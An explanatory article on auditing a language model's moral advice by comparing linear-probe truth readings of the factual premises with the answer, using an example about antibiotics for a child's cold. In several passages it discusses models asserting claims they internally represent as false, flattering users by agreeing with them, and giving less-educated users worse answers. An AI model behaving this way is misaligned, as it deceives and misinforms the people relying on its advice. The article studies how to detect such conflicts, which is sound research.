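# Comparing a language model's probed factual beliefs with the premises of its moral answers

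## The comparison, its parts and an example

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People ask these chatbots moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise that has become hard to fulfil or whether they treated a relative fairly. The answers usually depend on factual claims as well as values, and those claims can be false. Researchers have developed ways of estimating whether a model represents a statement as true from the numbers it computes while processing that statement. These methods could be used to check a moral answer by finding the factual claims it depends on, estimating whether the model represents them as true, and seeing whether the estimates agree with the answer.

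Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether they were right to insist on antibiotics for a child's cold. The chatbot says yes, because antibiotics will cure the cold sooner. That premise is false, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The parent comes away with a moral verdict ("you were right") that rests on a factual mistake.

That verdict depends on two claims. The first is a normative premise, a claim about what is good, right or owed, which here is that parents should do what helps a sick child recover. The second is an empirical premise, a factual claim that the answer states, presupposes or depends on, which here is that antibiotics cure colds. Someone who accepts the normative premise but rejects the empirical one has no reason to approve of what the parent did.

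Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, divide moral advice in a similar way. In their scheme, a model first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then judges whether an action's consequences satisfy the precept. One of their items concerns a doctor who helps a terminally ill patient die. The value is sanctity, the precept is to uphold the sanctity of life, and the evaluation is that the doctor fails to do so. Their benchmark grades both steps but assumes that models can work out an action's consequences. The antibiotics answer gets the consequences wrong. "The child gets better sooner" satisfies the precept "help your child recover", so a grader who checked only the evaluation step would find no error.

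### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of stages called layers, of which a large model has dozens. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The revisions add information from earlier tokens, so the activation for the full stop in "Antibiotics cure colds." can carry information about the whole sentence.

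Such a list is hard to interpret by eye, so researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers. They run statements of known truth value through the model, record the activations, and choose weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. The direction along which the probe separates them is called the truth direction, and the probe's score for a new statement is called a probe reading.

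Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) trained probes like this on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using plain statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy. This transfer is the most relevant result here because moral advice can rest on facts about anything, so a probe that worked only on the subject it was trained on would be of little use.

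However, Marks and Tegmark trained the probe only on simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from similar properties such as "commonly believed". The difference hardly matters for statements about cities, but it might matter a lot for the claim that antibiotics help with a cold, which many people wrongly believe.

### Running the check

An auditor would start with the answer's text and write out its empirical premise as a plain statement. This is easy in the parent's case because the answer gives its reason. It is harder when an answer assumes the premise without stating it.

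The auditor would then run "Antibiotics cure colds" through the same model and take a probe reading. The statement could stand alone, in a neutral context, or follow the parent's question and the model's answer, in an advice context, and the two readings could differ.

The next step is to compare the probe reading with the premise. The moral answer depends on the statement being true, so a reading clearly on the false side produces a flag, which is a conflict reported by the audit, rightly or wrongly. Interpreting the flag is the last step and probably the most difficult. The probe may have erred, the auditor may have worded the premise badly, or the premise may have played no part in producing the answer. Researchers also dispute whether a probe reading shows a belief at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024), for example, argues that an internal state can carry information without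 being a belief.

It is easier to ask the model whether antibiotics cure colds, and decent evidence supports trying that first. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They tested whether a single inferred number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict held-back outputs. For the most capable models it could, with ranking scores of 0.8 to 0.95 out of 1. When asked outright, those models gave probabilities that were fairly good measures of the inferred belief. None of this requires activations, which outsiders can't access for most commercial models.

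Even an auditor with access to a model's hidden states may not need a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traces a model's verdict from its hidden states to its output and finds that most of it is still present in the scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no" just before answering. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), the direction behind those scores gave 75% as much separation as the best probe direction. At 4 billion parameters, the two were indistinguishable.

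The reason to probe anyway is that a model's answers alone can't show whether it believes a claim or is going along with it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) makes this point about models that act as though a false statement in their instructions were true. They may believe the statement or may have learned to go along with it, so the study also reads their activations. The parent's question raises a milder form of the same worry because it invites a yes. A model that changes its advice to please the parent might also change its answer to a follow-up question.

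### Honest error, conflict and no settled view

"Antibiotics cure colds" is false, but the model may or may not represent it as false, and the difference changes what has gone wrong.

If the model believes the statement, its answer is an honest error. The parent received bad information, but the model had no better information to give. The obvious remedy is to correct what the model has learned.

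If the model believes the statement is false and its answer relies on it anyway, there is a conflict. More medical knowledge wouldn't help, because the model already has it. Marks and Tegmark start from the same contrast between models that do not know better and models that apparently do. As an example of the second kind, they cite an experiment in which assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt included the biography of a less-educated user. On that evidence, a parent whose writing suggests less education might get worse advice than the model could have given.

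*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting deception, similarly defines a knowing falsehood as a response that asserts at least one statement that the model, given the conversation so far, believes to be false. A conflict is slightly broader because it also covers unstated premises. For example, "Yes, you were right to push for them" asserts nothing about what antibiotics do, but someone defending that verdict would need the premise that they work.

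A model may have no settled view on some premises. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive, and the model answers that it is, because lobsters feel pain. That premise is contested, and the model may represent it as neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) defines this third state as one in which a model's internal knowledge sufficiently supports neither a statement nor its negation, and lists contested claims among the cases. A probe with only two outputs has to classify the lobster premise as true or false, so an audit that used one would flag or clear the answer more or less by chance.

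They built a probe with three outputs, tested it on 16 open models, and report a third signal distinct from both true and false. That is encouraging, but their examples of the third class use invented words, such as a city of "Staakess" in "Marbate", or a made-up drug for a made-up disease. Never having seen a word is different from having absorbed both sides of an argument about crustaceans, so a probe trained on the first may not detect the second. Even if the probe correctly showed that the model had no settled view, the lobster answer would be overconfident rather than in conflict with the model's beliefs, because it presents as fact something the model does not firmly represent as true or false.

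The comparison sets a model's answer beside the same model's internal state, without checking either against the facts. An honest error therefore passes without a flag, and the child still gets a useless drug. A correct answer can also be flagged. If a model had wrongly learned that antibiotics cure colds but repeated standard medical advice to the parent, its answer would conflict with its internal state even though the information was correct. Telling an honest error from a sound answer requires an outside source, such as a doctor or a reference book.

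Agreement between a model's probed beliefs and the empirical premises of its answer also doesn't show that the answer's values are good. For example, an answer might approve of sedating a feverish toddler because sedatives keep children quiet and parents may do whatever keeps a child quiet. The empirical premise is true, and the model presumably believes it. The answer would pass the check because its only fault is in the normative premise, which the check doesn't test.

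This comparison also differs from checking whether a model's moral answers agree with each other. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) does that second check by translating answers into logical formulas and looking for conflicts. In one scenario, the answer to one prompt treated respect for the right to the truth as an absolute obligation, while the answer to another made the obligation depend on prior conditions. A model could pass this test on every prompt and still base its advice on a claim it believes to be false.

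### Whether the parent would notice

A false premise in moral advice would do less damage if users examined the reasons behind the advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three online studies in the UK that are relevant to this. The studies used everyday dilemmas, including one in which someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

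In the first study, 189 participants read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The advice favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants marked on a 100-point slider what the person in the dilemma should do. The direction of the advice moved their judgments by roughly 13 points. The supposed source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the human as more trustworthy overall.

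The second study had 490 participants judge a dilemma before and after receiving advice. Between the two judgments, they chatted with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. For example, one useless reply to a question about teammates who weren't doing their share recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Judgments shifted by 18.5 points on average, and the chatbot's earlier performance had no detectable effect on how far people followed its advice.

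The third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for the advice. All the advice favoured the selfish option, with plausible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as laptops becoming sentient and resenting a low price. Advice with plausible reasons was no more persuasive than advice that only restated the dilemma and made a recommendation. Judgments moved about 7 points towards the advice when it gave no reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough.

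Many parents would find "Antibiotics will cure it sooner" a good enough reason. This is an extrapolation, because the studies didn't test reasons that were plausible but false. The third study also suggests that reasons add little, so the "yes" alone, rather than the false claim about antibiotics, may sway the parent. The premise is worth checking because the reader probably won't check it.

Moral advice also varies in its influence. In a dissertation that used nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, Wolff found that AI and human advice were about equally influential. But advice that appealed to duties reliably shifted choices, while advice that appealed to the greatest overall benefit had little effect.

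### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have run the whole comparison on moral answers, though researchers have tested its parts separately. Most work on the internals of moral judgment studies moral content rather than the facts behind it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains six linear probes, one for each category in a psychological theory of moral concerns, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) locates components in 14 models that affect how the models complete prompts ending in "is morally". Neither paper tests whether a model represents a factual premise as true. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of ethical reasoning in one small model, cautions that researchers must intervene on internal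 features to establish which ones influence a verdict, and this applies to premises as well.

The closest existing work is a study of trust, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026). It trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on synthetic documents that differed only in the motives they attributed to users of AI chatbots. One set described users as mostly helping others, another as mostly exploiting them. A truth probe, fitted on the original model using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, scored the account each copy was trained on higher than the rival accounts. The researchers then had the copies play a game in which a player with $10 sends some of it to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may return a share. When the partner had a record of exploitation, the copies trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents on average to a person, but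 $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return.

Kumar and colleagues have a probe reading and a socially loaded decision from the same model, which is most of what the comparison needs. They did not break an individual moral answer into its premises and compare those with the readings. One of their results also suggests that such a comparison could be messy. When the partner was an AI-chatbot user with a record of reciprocating, the two sets of copies expected nearly the same return on the full $10 ($14.90 and $15.20), but the copies trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 and the others sent about $8.60.

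## Finding the factual premises behind a moral answer

In the trust-game study, the researchers knew which claims to probe because they had written them into the training documents. An auditor who starts from a moral answer has to find the claims first. If the auditor picks a claim that the answer doesn't depend on, probing it gives no evidence about the answer, and each mistake like this distorts the audit's totals.

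### Four things an answer can assume

The chatbot's claim that antibiotics will cure the cold sooner is a stated reason, so the auditor can copy it almost word for word.

An answer can also take a claim for granted through its grammar. Suppose the chatbot had written, "It's good that you realised antibiotics would cure the cold." People can only realise things that are true, so the sentence commits the chatbot to the cure even though its purpose is to praise the parent. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition and the word that introduces it ("realised") a trigger. The usual test is to negate the sentence and check whether the commitment remains. "You didn't realise that antibiotics would cure the cold" still takes the cure for granted, as do "Did you realise...?" and "Perhaps you realised...", whereas negating the plain assertion "Antibiotics will cure the cold" removes the commitment.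 Triggers common in ordinary advice include verbs such as "regret" and "stop", and clauses that begin with "after" or "when".

Suppose the answer had been, "Yes, you were right to push for antibiotics. The poor thing had a cold." The reason supports the verdict only with the added premise that antibiotics help with colds. Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. No particular word triggers the missing premise, and the negation test won't find it. The auditor has to ask what else would need to be true for the reason to support the verdict.

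The last kind of assumption, the operative one, is the one that produced the answer. The model may have approved because it represented antibiotics as curing colds. Or training may have rewarded it for agreeing with worried parents, and it then generated a medical reason that fitted. Both processes can produce the same sentence, so finding the operative assumption requires experiments on the model. An auditor can find the other kinds from the text, identifying a stated reason by reading, a presupposition by grammar and a missing premise by logic (though less firmly, as the landfill example below shows).

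### False claims that come with the question

Users introduce presuppositions too. A parent might ask, "Was I wrong to be angry when the doctor refused the antibiotics that would have cured her?" A chatbot that replies "No, anyone would be angry" doesn't state the false claim that the antibiotics would have cured her, but doesn't correct it either.

Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, measured how often language models accept political falsehoods that a question presupposes. They wrote 1,104 German questions that each wrongly placed a politician at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a centre-left politician, spoke at the centre-right party's conference. The questions combined 23 presupposition triggers, which are wordings that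 take a claim for granted, with different sentence forms and with likely and unlikely activities, such as speeches and karaoke. Each model answered every question three times, and seven annotators classified the answers.

Sieker and colleagues deliberately made the falsehoods blatant enough that people would be expected to object. GPT-4o rejected the false claim in 84% of its answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, rejected it in 2% and accepted it in 92%. Llama-3-8B, also small, accepted it in half. The models are old and two of them are small, so these rates are a poor guide to what current chatbots do. The coding scheme is probably more useful to an auditor than the percentages. It has a third category for answers that neither accept nor reject the claim. Coding moral advice requires this category too, because a sentence like "Every parent worries about this" doesn't commit the chatbot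 to anything about antibiotics.

A companion study by the same group, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), comes closer to comparing a model's beliefs with its answers. The researchers took party positions from a German voting-advice tool. To estimate the model's knowledge, they asked directly whether a party held a position and whether it held the opposite one. They then asked a loaded question that presupposed the falsehood, to test whether the model would reject it. For example, the far-right AfD supports permanent border controls within the EU. When asked whether voters resented the party's *not* being in favour of them, Llama described angry voters. The paper reports that the models had significant difficulty rejecting false beliefs of this kind.

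A model that denies a claim when asked directly but accepts it in a loaded question shows something very like a conflict between a probed belief and a premise, except that direct questioning replaces the probe. Auditors of moral advice should therefore look for premises in the user's question as well as in the answer, because a bare "yes" can accept whatever the question assumes.

### Reconstructing what is missing

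Experiments bear on only some steps of the procedure proposed here. The auditor first asks the parent's question many times, because a single answer may be unrepresentative. Even verdicts vary between runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, put 2,939 everyday dilemmas to four models three times each. GPT-4.1's verdict varied across the three runs in 3.9% of cases, and DeepSeek V3's in 13.4%. The reasons behind the verdicts probably vary more, since there are many more ways to justify a verdict than to state one. If 17 of 20 answers mention a faster recovery, the auditor has a premise worth testing. If only two do, the claim still matters to a parent who received one of those answers, but it does little to explain why the model usually approves.

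Next the auditor fills in the missing premises, and a language model can help. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 a premise and a conclusion and asked for one, two or three short statements to connect them. Software then translated every sentence into a logical formula, treated parts of formulas with similar enough wording as equivalent, and checked whether the conclusion followed.

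They ran this on 250 items from each of two datasets, and in every item the conclusion should follow. One dataset consists of short stories with a gap in the middle. The software derived the conclusion in 49.6% of these stories with no added premise and in 71.6% with three generated premises. The other dataset consists of arguments with a missing link, and there the figure rose from 27.6% to 56.0%.

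The correct premises supplied with the datasets barely helped, reaching only 52.0% and 29.2%. The generated premises are unlikely to be that much better than the correct ones, and more likely scored higher because their three small steps gave the word-matching method more words to match. The experiments also scored fixed sets of premises, and Feng and Hunter say they did not evaluate unrestricted generation, so the results don't show how often a model would recover the premise a writer had in mind.

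A follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), used a harder test set of 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, divided equally between support, contradiction and no relation. This time the researchers told the model how the statements were related before it wrote the connecting steps. Accuracy at recovering the relation rose from 42.6% with no added premises to 55.5% with four steps, where guessing would give about 33%. That is a modest result, given that the model had been told the relation. An auditor would also know the relation in advance, because the word "because" in the chatbot's reply shows which statement is meant to support the other. But a model told that a conclusion follows may invent steps leading to it, even if the original writer had none in mind.

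In one of their examples, the premise is that landfills smell and the conclusion is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. When asked for one connecting premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for a chain, it wrote that odour is a sign of poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the air, that polluted air damages health, and so on. Both versions support the conclusion, but the single premise is mostly a judgment about smells, so an auditor has almost nothing to probe. The chain contains several factual claims that could each be false.

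Validity alone doesn't determine which missing premise to add, because any gap in an argument can be closed with a premise of the form "if the reason holds, the conclusion holds". For the parent, that would be "If a child has a cold, parents should insist on antibiotics." This makes the argument valid but hides the medical claim inside a rule about what parents should do. The auditor therefore also has to separate the facts from the values in the reconstruction, so that someone could accept one and reject the other.

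Even then, several reconstructions may remain. "You did the right thing" could assume that antibiotics cure colds, that they prevent complications, or that parents should always push doctors to take a sick child seriously. If the answer gives no reason, the auditor could flag it only when every plausible reconstruction includes a claim that the model represents as false, but this would miss some real conflicts. The auditor could instead flag each reconstruction separately and report the result as conditional ("a conflict, if this was the reason"). This catches more cases but leaves the reader to judge which reason is most likely.

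### Sorting and rewriting the premises

The auditor now has a list of claims and must decide which are factual. A formal model by Galatolo and colleagues helps show where factual claims enter moral reasoning. In it, the assistant lists the actions available to the person and assigns each its probable consequences before checking them against any precept. The precepts are specific to each situation because the researchers doubt that any precept is valid everywhere. When they tested open models on this kind of reasoning, the results varied considerably. The clearest weakness was in abductive reasoning, which works back from a case to a plausible explanation.

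Most empirical premises are about probable consequences, such as "antibiotics will make the child better sooner". Others describe the situation, such as "the child has a cold". These need different treatment because the model can't have learned from its training data what was wrong with this particular child. Its only source is what the parent said, so probing the claim without the preceding conversation would be meaningless.

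| Claim behind "you were right" | Kind | Statement to probe |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics will cure the cold sooner | Empirical | Antibiotics help people recover from colds. |
| The child had a cold | Empirical, but known only from the parent | None |
| Parents should do what helps a sick child recover | Normative | None |
| The drug did the child no harm | Mixed | Antibiotics rarely cause side effects in children. |

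Claims that mix fact and evaluation cause the most trouble. Calling an effect a "harm" usually both describes it and judges it to be bad. Two people can agree that a child had a day of diarrhoea after taking the drug and still disagree about whether the drug harmed her, because one of them thinks a day of discomfort is too minor to count. Someone who calls it "cruel" to leave a child's cold untreated makes three claims: that the child suffers, that treatment would have spared her, and that whoever withheld it was wrongly indifferent. Philosophers call such words thick terms, and they disagree about whether the factual part can be separated cleanly from the evaluative part.

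An auditor who probes "Leaving a cold untreated is cruel" won't know whether the result reflects the model's medical beliefs or its moral disapproval. The auditor can write out the factual part as its own statement ("Colds last longer without antibiotics"), though this loses some of the original meaning. Two auditors may separate the factual and moral parts of the same word differently, so it would help to have both do it independently and to report how often they agree.

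Every statement should make sense alone. No one can judge whether "It'll clear up faster with them" is true until the pronouns are replaced with the things they refer to. A sentence that makes two claims should be split into two statements.

It is better to probe the weakest statement that would still support the verdict. "Antibiotics cure colds" is false partly because nothing cures colds, and a model could represent it as false while still representing antibiotics as somewhat helpful, which is all the parent's verdict needs. If the model represents even that weaker claim as false, it has no factual basis left for the advice.

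### Reversing the fact

The auditor can test whether the verdict depends on one of the listed supporting claims by stating the opposite in the prompt. For example, the auditor can add "Antibiotics have no effect on colds" to the parent's question and leave the rest unchanged. If the chatbot stops approving, the verdict seems to depend on the premise. If it still approves, the premise may have played no part in the verdict.

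The added sentence must change only the fact. If the parent writes "I knew that antibiotics don't work on colds", the story is now about a parent who knowingly demanded a useless drug, and the verdict may change for that reason alone. Presenting the fact as something the parent learned later avoids this. It may also reveal an ambiguity in the original answer, because "you were right" can mean that the decision was good or that the parent wasn't to blame. If the answer meant that the parent wasn't to blame, the model might give the same verdict whether or not antibiotics work on colds.

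An unchanged verdict has other explanations too. The model may have a second reason that is enough by itself, such as the view that parents acting in good faith deserve support. The verdict then didn't depend on the medical claim, although the parent still received that claim and may act on it next winter. The model may also not accept the reversed fact, though this is unlikely for antibiotics, where the reversed fact is true and widely published. But to test an answer with a true premise, the auditor has to tell the model something false, and the model may reject it or answer as if it were true without accepting it.

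A change of verdict is also ambiguous, because verdicts change for many reasons. How much weight a change deserves depends on how much the model's verdicts shift when something morally relevant changes and when nothing relevant does.

### How far relevant changes move a verdict

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studies how context affects models' moral judgments, using a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. Each of its 302 base scenarios offers a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang is holding hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The dataset includes up to three variations of each scenario. In the hostage case, one adds that killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes, one describes the hostages' screams, and one replaces the hostages with "your family".

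The study tested 22 models, sampling 60 answers per scenario across three question formats and both orders of the options. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the family version had the largest effect, at about 12 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, at about 8.

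These shifts are small for changes that most people would consider relevant. If reversing a fact has an effect of similar size, comparing one answer before with one after usually won't reveal it. Even 60 answers on each side may be too few, because when the verdict is near 50–50, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer could detect smaller shifts because they averaged over many scenarios, which an auditor testing one premise can't do. However, reversing the antibiotics claim may have a larger effect than their changes did, because it removes the only stated reason for the verdict, while their changes added a consideration to a dilemma that already had strong ones on both sides.

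The screams add distress without changing what either choice would bring about, but they still changed the models' verdicts. An auditor who reverses a fact in vivid language therefore can't tell whether the fact or the language changed the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge a related gap in their study, which had no control for morally irrelevant changes. Any added clause might have produced some of the 5 to 15 points.

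### How far irrelevant changes move it

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the missing control, though on different dilemmas and models. Their dilemmas came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Some rewrites made surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Others added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." The viewpoint rewrites retold the story in the third person or in a first-person version without the forum's jargon. Four other models then produced 129,156 judgments, each choosing one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, nobody was, or the post didn't give enough information.

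| Model | Three runs on the original post disagreed | Verdict changed after surface edit | After persuasive cue | After viewpoint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column of figures as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits add little instability beyond it. This may slightly understate the effect of those edits. A post counts toward the floor if any of three runs disagreed, whereas the other columns compare one new verdict with the majority of those three. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one, so the floor probably overstates how often a rerun would change the verdict. For GPT-4.1, surface edits change verdicts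 at a rate above even this floor.

The viewpoint result is much larger and harder to interpret. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the core conflict intact in every one. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite mostly removed the forum's vocabulary, yet it still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The paper also mentions evaluation prompts tailored to each format, so the different instructions may account for part of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change who seems responsible.

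In one of their cases, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and left the facts unchanged, three of the four blamed him.

In the fact-reversal test, one changed verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depends on the premise. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor tests 100 premises, 30 of which affect the verdict, and that reversing one of those 30 changes the verdict 60% of the time. That gives 18 genuine changes. Adding an irrelevant sentence changed 8.1% of verdicts in the Reddit study. At that rate, the other 70 premises would produce about 6 false signs of dependence, and about three-quarters of all the changes would be genuine. If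 the auditor also retold the story while reversing the fact, the 24.3% rate might apply. There would then be about 17 false signs, and only about half of the changes would be genuine.

The auditor should therefore keep the narrator, instructions and layout unchanged and add one plain sentence stating the reversed fact, always in the same place. In some runs, an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a remark about the weather, should go there instead. The evidence is how much more often the verdict changes with the reversed fact than with the irrelevant sentence.

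Borderline cases need extra care because their verdicts are the least stable. Verdicts that blamed the other party changed only 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often (the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0%). The case of a well-meaning parent with a sick child may well get a no-fault verdict.

The format of a question can affect the verdict as much as its content does. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation, changed 22.5%. Four models built to reason at length before answering were not much steadier, changing 19.4% of their verdicts in the same part of the study.

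Presenting the dilemma without any instructions changed 55% of the verdicts. Some of that is measurement error, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same job agreed only 66% of the time. But the share of replies that blamed the narrator clearly fell, from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict.

Parents who consult a chatbot get free-form replies. If an auditor makes the model choose between "right" and "wrong", changes are easy to count, but the auditor may be testing a verdict that the parent would never have received. It seems better to run the test on ordinary replies and then sort them by whether they fault the parent. The annotators agreed on that simpler division 89% of the time.

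## Reading truth values from a model's activations

The auditor now has a plain statement, "Antibiotics help people recover from colds," and some evidence that the verdict depends on it. Next, the auditor estimates whether the model represents the statement as true. This requires a probe trained on other statements to distinguish true from false.

### Building the probe

The auditor first collects statements whose truth value nobody disputes, half true and half false. Marks and Tegmark filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so true and false statements have the same structure. The balance should hold within each topic. If most of the true statements were about cities and most of the false ones about medicine, a probe could do well by detecting the topic.

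A probe can also take a less obvious shortcut and track probability instead of truth, because true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the sentence. For negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the sentence false. Including negated statements in the training set therefore makes the probe less likely to track probability, and it improved accuracy on other datasets.

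Next the auditor runs every statement through the model and records one activation for each, usually at the last token, which can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice by giving LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replacing its activations, one at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement was among the changes that moved the model's output towards "true". They then used the activation at the full stop rather than the last word, because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by word. For example, all statements ending in "China" grouped together, whether true or false.

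A model with 32 layers produces 32 activations for that full stop, so the auditor also has to choose a layer. Auditors usually fit a probe at each layer and compare the probes on statements kept out of training. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, picks the layer with the highest AUROC on such a set. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For moral advice, the held-out statements should cover different topics from the training statements. The auditor should reserve a further set of topics for reporting the probe's accuracy, because the chosen layer's score on the topics used to select it will be partly due to luck.

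In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose a layer without fitting any probes. For each layer, they divide the variance in activations between true and false statements by the variance within each group, then take the layer with the highest ratio. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked at layer 12. In the older Llama-2-7B, it peaked clearly only for statements about Spanish words.

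All of this requires access to the model's weights (its parameters), so most published results concern open models, whose developers release the weights. An outsider could run a closed chatbot's advice through an open model, but this would show how the open model represents the claim about antibiotics, and the chatbot may represent it differently.

### From activations to a reading

The simplest probe uses a difference of means. The auditor averages the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and of the false ones ($\mu^-$), and subtracts:

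$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \theta \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is the activation of a new statement, $\theta$ is the truth direction, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the overall average from every activation, then convert the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

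A logistic probe uses the same function but finds its weights by trial and adjustment:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-[y \log p(x) + (1-y)\log(1-p(x))]$, where $y$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This penalty grows quickly as the probe's probability for the wrong label approaches 1.

The two methods can find different directions. If an unrelated feature, such as sentence length, partly overlaps with truth in the activations, training tilts the logistic probe's direction to reduce the interference. This improves classification of the training data but moves the probe away from the direction that represents truth. Marks and Tegmark give this as a reason to prefer the difference of means, although the two methods were about equally accurate in the larger models.

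A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Real activations have thousands of entries, but these have two.

| Training statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 1) | 10 |
| Seven is larger than two (true) | (5, 3) | 18 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Two is larger than seven (false) | (1, 2) | 5 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the truth direction is (3, 1). The score for "Paris is in France" is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The average score is 14 for the true statements and 4 for the false ones.

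A raw score of 7 means little unless one knows those averages, so it helps to rescale:

$$r(x) = \frac{\theta \cdot x - \theta \cdot \mu^-}{\theta \cdot \mu^+ - \theta \cdot \mu^-}$$

The calibrated reading $r$ is 0 at the mean of the false statements and 1 at the mean of the true ones. The formula is a convention for the audit and has not been tested as a measure of belief, though Marks and Tegmark use the same two means to set how far they shift an activation when they try to make a model treat a false statement as true. In the example, $r$ is the score minus 4, divided by 10. If "Antibiotics help people recover from colds" has the activation (2, 1), its score is 7 and its reading is 0.3.

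A reading of 0.3 doesn't mean the model gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. Readings can even fall outside 0 to 1, such as the 1.4 for "Seven is larger than two". Computing the two means from held-out statements is safer, because a probe usually separates its own training statements better than new ones.

The auditor should then probe the negation, "Antibiotics do not help people recover from colds", and combine the two readings:

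$$\bar{r}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,r(s) + 1 - r(\text{not } s)\,]$$

If the claim reads 0.3 and its negation reads 0.9, the negation-averaged reading is (0.3 + (1 − 0.9))/2 = 0.2. Averaging removes any influence that raises or lowers both readings equally. Suppose medical vocabulary adds 0.2 to every reading. The claim would then read 0.5, which on its own would suggest that the model has no view either way. The negation would read 1.1, and the average would still be 0.2.

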